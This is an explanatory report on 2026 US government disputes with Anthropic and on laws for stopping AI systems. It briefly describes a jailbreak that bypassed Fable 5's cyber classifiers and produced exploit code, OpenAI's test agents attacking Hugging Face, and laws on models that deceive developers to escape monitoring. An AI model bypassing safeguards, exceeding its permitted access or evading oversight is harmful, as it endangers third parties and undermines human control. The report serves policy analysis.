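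The 180 days ended at the start of September. When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, Michael said "Not for sort of war activities" and not for the purposes Anthropic refused, which does not rule out other uses. The government had also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

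### The August judgment

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the two laws have separate routes for appeal. On 26 March, Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supplies during a war. Anthropic could therefore work with civilian agencies, but the Pentagon could still exclude it.

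Lin found in the final judgment on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Under the First Amendment, a company in Anthropic's position must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

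She relied mainly on the sequence of events. The Pentagon had worked under the two restrictions for about two years while granting Anthropic high security clearances and praising Claude. Nobody in the record called the company a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The punishment came on social media the day after Amodei's public refusal, before officials had begun the formal process. In his memo, Michael then attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

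The government replied that a company that silently refused its terms would have posed the same risk, and that it would not have kept negotiating if speech had been the problem. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought the government might well have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public. She also noted that the government now claimed to fear secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said, so accepting the contract would not have removed that fear.

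Courts give the government more leeway to act against the speech of its own employees and contractors. Lin held that this leeway did not apply because Hegseth had gone well beyond ending a contract when he told other companies whom they could do business with. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test more favorable to the government.

Anthropic also won on other grounds. The government had given it no chance to respond before acting. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk in this case's law, which requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon admitted procedural errors, and its record did not show what milder measures it had considered. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also emphasised that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked. Her judgment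 protected Anthropic from wider punishment but gave it no right to restrict a military that no longer wanted its product.

### The September appeal and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit ruled on the second law on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt its use.

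Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse tasks. The company's "noble intentions" did not matter, because this law, unlike the one Lin considered, does not mention an adversary. The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

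The judges deferred considerably to the government's security concerns. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved unclear points of law in his favour. They found support in the refusals government users had encountered and in the dispute over the overseas operation, which they thought left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter a deployed Claude, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This is the weaker part of the reasoning, because any such update would have to pass the Pentagon's own tests. The trained refusals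 are a better basis because they remain in the model when the military uses it in battle.

On free speech, the majority held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Lin had concluded the opposite from many of the same events. One reason may be that she was judging the whole campaign, including the ban on unrelated business, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is much closer to an ordinary decision not to buy.

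Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. In her view, the surrounding words show that Congress meant deceptive or subversive interference, which does not include a company openly enforcing known restrictions on its own product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary instead of what Congress said about the threats it had in mind.

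The majority's reading also seems to cover every major AI company. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, and the majority treats this training as manipulation whatever its purpose. The law still requires the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But if courts defer to him on those findings too, he can exclude the supplier he chooses with little to stop him.

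Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, Foretek (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

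Until it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Contractors may use it in other work, and civilian agencies may buy it. Steptoe notes that the Pentagon has not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, and that it has told some contractors to remove Claude from systems the law may not cover.

### Who should decide

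In the government's view, voters elect a president, not Amodei, to command the armed forces. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. Anthropic's executives write their restrictions in advance, without knowing the operation or its stakes, and soldiers could die if Claude refused to help at the wrong moment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military something essential and then reserving control over its lawful uses.

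Anthropic said it agreed that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. On weapons, it argued that it knows better than its customers where Claude fails, and that a lethal weapon is a bad place to discover a failure. Its argument on surveillance had less to do with reliability. It said that AI can combine scattered information about millions of people, and that a use may be legal only because legislators never imagined it. That is a political judgment, so the government's complaint about unelected executives is stronger here. But the company was only declining to sell its own product for that purpose, not asking to make the judgment for the country.

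The Pentagon and Anthropic agree on more than their public statements suggest. Both accept that the Pentagon runs military operations and that a company may refuse to sell. When a buyer and a seller cannot agree on terms, the buyer can usually go elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do so. The government's further measures, especially the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, are harder to justify by its need for reliable software.

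The dispute was also narrower than some officials made it sound. Michael said in November that Anthropic's terms prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, but RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, reports that Anthropic allowed weapons development. Lin's account of the negotiations mentions only two remaining restrictions.

Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of some work, at least formally. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. It survived comfortably and went public in November at a value that CNBC put at almost $2 trillion. A smaller supplier might not have survived, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI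 and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeal, but both companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon for lawful purposes generally.

With those suppliers available, the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons depend mostly on what the law forbids, and the Pentagon's own lawyers interpret the law first. The main American restriction on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can change. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

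## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On the Pentagon's closed networks, Anthropic could object to a use of Claude but couldn't stop it. In June 2026 the positions were reversed. The US government wanted two new Claude models taken offline, but Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the servers they ran on. Officials spent a morning trying and failing to persuade the company to withdraw them. That evening the Commerce Department sent a letter that forced it to withdraw both models worldwide.

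### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block what looks like help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend computer networks could use it.

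Two days later Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The times below are Eastern and come mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| When | What happened |
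|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon reports the bypass; at least five other companies also call officials that night or the next morning |
| Friday 12 June, morning | Officials urge Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and it does not |
| 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's side's account, the government gives it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
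| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The models were still running when the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m. Anthropic took them down only after receiving a written order that threatened penalties. The government could have objected earlier. Anthropic had told it about the planned release several times, according to Axios' source, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

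### The evidence and the fix

The letter described no incident or test result. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence and that the directive appeared to rest on Amazon's report. In that report, the bypass got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking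 officials to lift the controls.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a much graver account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks claimed that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or pull the model. Another official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

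The two sides were partly considering different things. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had produced, while officials worried about what the model could do if a bypass got further past its safeguards. Weaker models could match Amazon's results, but that doesn't settle the officials' worry. Anthropic's better evidence was that thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the American and British governments, had found no method that broadly unlocked the model's cyber abilities.

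The government did not disclose whatever evidence it had on this point. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). But Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding.

Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic reports that the center tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's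 account is right about the old safeguards, the emergency was less urgent than the order implied.

The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, faster warnings about bypasses, and computing power for testing.

### Why Anthropic complied

As Perez notes, the government did not publish the directive, but reporters soon obtained copies. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes its threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the directive, which required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", anywhere. The directive cited a rule about foreign military intelligence and a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology, but did not explain how these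 models helped a foreign army. Perez nonetheless calls its legal basis unstated.

Commerce had used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would normally need. Kessler told the committee that, unlike an ordinary licence decision, such a letter does not require the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off.

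Anthropic had grounds to challenge the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main one:

1. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.
2. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code.
3. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has ruled that merely potential access to a technology does not release it.
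4. Using the model is therefore probably not an export, wherever the user comes from.

Commerce could reply that a foreign rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access eventually gives away the technology. Rozenshtein adds that some answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. He finds the order's legal basis plausible, but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, apparently because members thought the law did not already cover it.

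Anthropic would have had to risk prosecution until a judge ruled if it wanted to test these arguments with the models still running. It had recently filed confidentially to go public, and was already in court over the supply-chain designation. By complying, it lost the use of two models but kept negotiations open, and its engineers were at the Commerce Department by Monday.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its product on Fable 5, sued instead. It asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little left to cancel.

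### An order about foreigners that stopped everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It could estimate users' locations from their internet connections, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lawful permanent residents did not count as foreign, so even a passport would not always have shown whether the order covered someone.

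Even a good check would have wrongly cleared many foreigners. As an invented example, suppose ten million people in the United States use the model, 5% of them are foreigners under the rules, and the check wrongly clears 1% of those. Then 5,000 people would be using the model in breach of the order, and the company would be answerable for each of them. The company had no grace period in which to build even that check, so switching the models off for everyone was the safe way to comply.

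Amodei telephoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the order would take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Export law deals with foreign countries and foreign people, and gives Commerce no obvious power to stop Americans at home from using an American product. But the service had no way to separate foreign users from Americans, so barring foreigners shut it down for everyone.

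The same order may not stop a deployment a second time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. A company with such controls could obey the order and keep serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model. Mythos 5 could return first partly because its users were few and known.

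### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-5.6, without being ordered to. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Gizmodo, citing The Information, reports that Lutnick also advised Sam Altman against even a limited launch until other agencies had agreed.

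OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and the government approved each customer's access, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but that agreeing to it was the best way to get to a wider release within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the wider release came on 9 July.

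Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI first signed in 2024. An executive order in early June had added a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, but expressly did not authorise compulsory licences for new models. So OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's best models offline. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

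It is uncertain how much this threat mattered, because OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials for weeks. Agreeing was also easier for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because most of OpenAI's customers waited an extra 13 days for a model they had never used, while Anthropic's customers lost one that some had already built into their products.

### Whether a government should have this power

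Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and Amodei had argued for that power in an essay days before the letter arrived. A company that judges the safety of its own product has a large financial stake in the result. Officials also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the bypass as an isolated problem instead of pausing access and fixing it. If the danger had been as serious as Sacks claimed, a hearing lasting several weeks would have come too late.

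In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which strengthened the case for some public power to intervene. Five senators cited the attack in a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026) and argued that the government could not be passive. But they also objected to how the government had acted in June. They asked what standard a model must fail, which agency decides, whether outside experts can take part, and how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal. They wanted Congress to write the rules. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act had been before Congress since July.

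Four House members had already asked more pointed questions in a letter of 18 June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They noted that the interim-controls law has its own requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and asked whether Commerce had met them. They also asked what facts showed a military-intelligence risk and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

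A government can act in an emergency and still have its decision reviewed afterwards. The June letter applied "until further notice" and set no date by which anyone had to justify it. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the letter gave no facts for it to respond to. The administration assessed the evidence, imposed the restriction and decided when Anthropic had done enough, which is the combination of judgment and force that Hamilton thought dangerous.

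Anthropic also had reason to doubt that the administration was neutral. Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similarly capable models. This is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it. The warnings came from Amazon and other companies, and the government restored access to the models in under three weeks.

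### Copies the order could not recall

Besides restricting online access, the order required a licence to send the models themselves out of the country, move them from one foreign country to another, or pass them on within one, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But Commerce had more practical power over people who only sent questions to Anthropic's servers, whom it could cut off in an evening, even though its legal argument for restricting them was the weakest.

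If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, a letter to the company three days later could not have recalled the copies already downloaded. Running a downloaded copy does not count as exporting it. Commerce could have sent further letters to American websites hosting copies, but even those would have been legally doubtful, because the export rules exempt software already in wide public circulation.

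The American government could have stopped unpublished copies abroad only where Anthropic ran the servers. To stop a copy in a German bank's own data centre, it would have needed leverage over the bank or help from Germany.

The House members asked whether openly downloadable models with the same abilities remained in unrestricted use. Anthropic's tests suggest that at least one did. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, found the same flaws as Fable 5 and could write the same demonstration.

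## Laws and pledges on who may stop an AI system

The June 2026 order stopped two models before anyone had shown that they caused harm, but systems that do cause harm usually keep running. Perez studied about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, and kept the 1,213 in which an AI system was central to the harm. Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of these, about 80%.

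In the other 241 incidents, an organisation usually stopped the system. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut the system off in 34. In 2016, for example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after it began posting racist messages. In 2019 the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. Automatic cutoffs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32 cases.

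Only two incidents in the database involved a system that resisted a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco. Research on off-switches focuses mainly on resistance to shutdown, which has so far been rare in practice, though most systems in the database were too simple to resist.

### Missing authority and missing technology

For each incident in which nobody stopped the system, Perez asked whether someone could have. He found none where stopping it was impossible in principle. In 340 cases, someone had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, either the technology to stop it did not exist or nobody had the authority to require its use.

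COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is his example of missing authority. American courts kept using it for years after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. Technology, rather than authority, was missing in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras could not distinguish from a bright sky, and no law could have stopped the car in time.

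| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational, such as deepfakes and defamation | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

Authority was missing in 80% of these cases, but in only 20% of those involving physical harm. The pattern also reversed for agents, which Perez defines as systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agent cases. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the result is weak evidence about programs like the one that deleted Yue's emails.

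People stopped agents in 32% of incidents and simpler systems in 18%. They may watch agents more closely, or agents may be more dangerous. Perez's data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### How far to trust the figures

Perez wrote the classification rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify every incident. He resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had set beforehand, and decided the disputed cases about agents and physical harm himself.

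The models' answers about what had stopped the system matched in 80% of the retained incidents, but their answers about whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60%. Adjusted for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Matching answers could also be wrong, and when Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases with matching answers, he changed the answer in five.

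Some of the classifications are hard to reconcile. In 2016 a security robot hit a small child in a California shopping mall, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because the harm was already complete, but he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. He also lists Robodebt as stopped by a court, because of the order in Amato's case, though he notes that the government had already abandoned the practice.

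The finding about missing authority depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content. He counted them as cases of missing legal authority because victims had no legal remedy that worked across borders. But he also recorded that no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance, so they could equally be counted as cases of missing technology. If all 236 informational cases in the authority column moved to the technology column, which is more than this objection requires, the share with missing authority would fall from 80% to 43%.

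Perez's figures are better evidence of how people stop harmful AI systems once the harm is public than of how often they stop them. The database collects things that went wrong, so it will seldom include cases where a company quietly switches off a faulty system before anyone notices. Perez acknowledges this bias. Because of it, 80% should not be read as the rate at which people fail to stop AI systems in general.

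### Forty sets of rules

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies written for AI, and found a binding requirement about stopping in only seven:

- The EU's AI Act requires a stop function in some systems and lets authorities order withdrawals.
- South Korea has two laws. Under the older one, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, but the science minister can only recommend that companies build one. The newer law lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation.
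- Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies require the same.
- China has two sets of rules that let regulators suspend a service, one for generative AI and one for humanlike chatbots.
- California requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made.

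Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a running system. The others provide for blocking a service or a use of it. None of the seven laws covers servers, chips or the power supply, and none fully specifies when a stopped system may restart. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe when the companies would delay or withhold a model, but do not provide for stopping one that is already running.

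California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report incidents in which a model deceives them to escape their monitoring and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. The state office that receives the report has no power under these laws to stop the model.

Governments have powers beyond those in laws written for AI. The June directive used export law, and the grounding of the 737 MAX used aviation law. The US Federal Trade Commission has used its general powers to make Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete face-recognition models trained on pictures it had used without proper consent. It also got a court order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. But these powers are not always well suited to AI. The commission had to accept Everalbum's sworn statement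 that it had deleted the models, because outsiders can't easily check for copies.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act divides the work of stopping a system among the company that supplies it, the organisation that uses it and the authorities. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk.

Article 14 applies to the supplier, which the Act calls the provider. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to build the software so that people can oversee it while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. When software that ranks applications stops, the applications wait. An agent halfway through paying a company's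 invoices is harder to stop safely, because some invoices will have been paid and others won't.

Article 26 requires the employer, called the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the employer has reason to think that the software may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use and tell the provider and the national authority. But the provider writes the instructions, and Perez points out that the employer can't inspect the model and so has no independent means of finding such dangers.

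Suppose the overseer notices that, for a month, the software has rejected every applicant over fifty. She can press the stop button, and her employer must then suspend its own use. Other employers can keep using the same software until the provider or an authority acts. The national authority has no power over the stop button, but if a system breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within fifteen working days at most. A recall can include disabling the system.

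Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The request is binding, since Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring it. A panel of independent scientists can warn the EU's AI Office that a model poses a risk, but the panel can't force the provider to open the model to inspection or the Commission to act.

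| Measure | Who may order it | Who carries it out | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop function built by the provider (Article 14) | The deployer's overseer | The overseer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Suspension of use (Article 26) | The deployer, which must suspend in some cases | The deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Withdrawal or recall of a high-risk system (Article 79) | National authority | Provider or another company in the supply chain | 2 August 2026, though the high-risk duties come later |
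| Withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model (Article 93) | European Commission | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed the Act's duties on high-risk systems. For uses the Act lists, such as hiring, the deadline has moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, it has moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

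Articles 14 and 26 may not apply to many AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but are high-risk only if they perform a listed use or form part of a regulated product. An assistant that tidies an inbox would probably not qualify, even if it deleted many emails. They also argue that the Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to systems designed to work mostly without people.

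The duty to act can also fall on a company that doesn't run the system. If the employer sold the ranking software under its own name, it would legally become the provider. The original developer might still run the model on its own servers, but would owe the employer only information, technical access and other help. Perez notes that the Act requires this help for proving that the system meets the rules and does not mention stopping the system.

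### Whether overseers can do the job

The power to stop an AI system helps only if the person who holds it can tell when to use it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies and argued that the evidence does not support their central assumption that people can usually tell when to intervene. People often accept an algorithm's advice when it is wrong and override it when it is right.

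Green's other objection is that these policies make bad systems look respectable. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the employee who checks its results, and blame that employee when it fails. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. Australia's welfare department might have struggled to meet these requirements for Robodebt, because it would have had to defend income averaging in public.

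Article 14 partly addresses the first objection by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But awareness is a weak remedy, particularly for someone who has hundreds of results to check in a day.

Checking individual decisions and stopping a system are different jobs. Crootof, Kaminski and Price make a similar distinction in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which treats correcting errors and stopping the system in an emergency as two of several roles for people in automated systems. To know when to stop the software, the overseer in the hiring example only needs to notice that nobody over fifty has passed. She does not need to judge each applicant better than the software does. But she can notice the pattern only if she sees the results together. If the employer shows her one application at a time, she will have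 no reason to use her stop button.

Green's prior approval also can't catch a fault that appears after the system is in use, so somebody still has to watch the system and have the power to stop it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no general law for stopping AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Their announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a duty on developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The bill, H.R. 9917, would work as follows:

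1. The Department of Homeland Security writes detailed rules within 90 days, through its cybersecurity agency.
2. Each covered company maintains the means to stop its model answering, cut off a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.
3. After a serious incident, the company reports to the department within 15 days.
4. The department consults the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and may then order the company to slow or stop the system.
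5. The company carries out the order. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The department has five days to decide, and the company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

A bipartisan bill would let the government order an AI system shut down, and the company would have to carry out the order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that companies would face fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain the switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order to use it.

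Some companies might be able to afford even the larger fine. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A system earning $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so a $20 million daily fine would soon be ruinous. A system earning $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day. Its owner could pay the fine and keep most of the revenue, though it would also have to explain to customers and investors why it was defying a safety order.

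The revenue test could also leave out new models. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the Commerce Department's letter arrived, so it had earned nothing the year before. The bill would have covered it only if the department's rules counted revenue from earlier versions.

The bill also might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the system must be one that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, and one of the models was unreleased. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, but the unreleased model would still not meet the second requirement.

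Hugging Face ended the July intrusion without any such law, but only on its own systems. Its security staff detected and stopped the activity with help from the company's AI agents.

Perez sees the bill as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. He credits it with requiring companies to preserve the model's weights and records when they stop it, so investigators can find out what happened. However, an order would have no time limit, and the bill sets no conditions for turning the system back on. The department also depends on the company to report the incident, and 15 days is a long time if an agent is still breaking into computers.

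On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which should help him promote the bill in the next Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

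A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the bill covers development as well as products, it might apply to a dangerous internal test. As introduced, it would prevent states from adding some duties of their own. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published an outline in November that would keep stricter state laws, but had not yet released new bill text.

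### Government or company control

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that companies can't be left to decide alone. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models. A company loses money when it stops a popular model, and it usually knows more than anyone else about what the model can do. If it hides or misjudges a danger, outsiders may not know enough to object.

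President Trump has sided with the companies, even while some of their leaders were asking for more regulation. He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" in September, and later praised AI executives for policing themselves. A better argument for leaving the decision with companies is that they run the machines and know what else will fail if a model stops. Another is that a government can use a stop to punish a company it dislikes, and some suspected that the June 2026 directive did this.

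The bill addresses only some of these concerns. A company that controls the switch can shut a model down in an orderly way and warn customers who depend on it, but it can also stall or tell the department that a complete shutdown is impossible. If the government controlled the switch, for example through a chip off-switch, the company could not hold up a shutdown in these ways, but hackers and vindictive officials would have something more valuable to seize.

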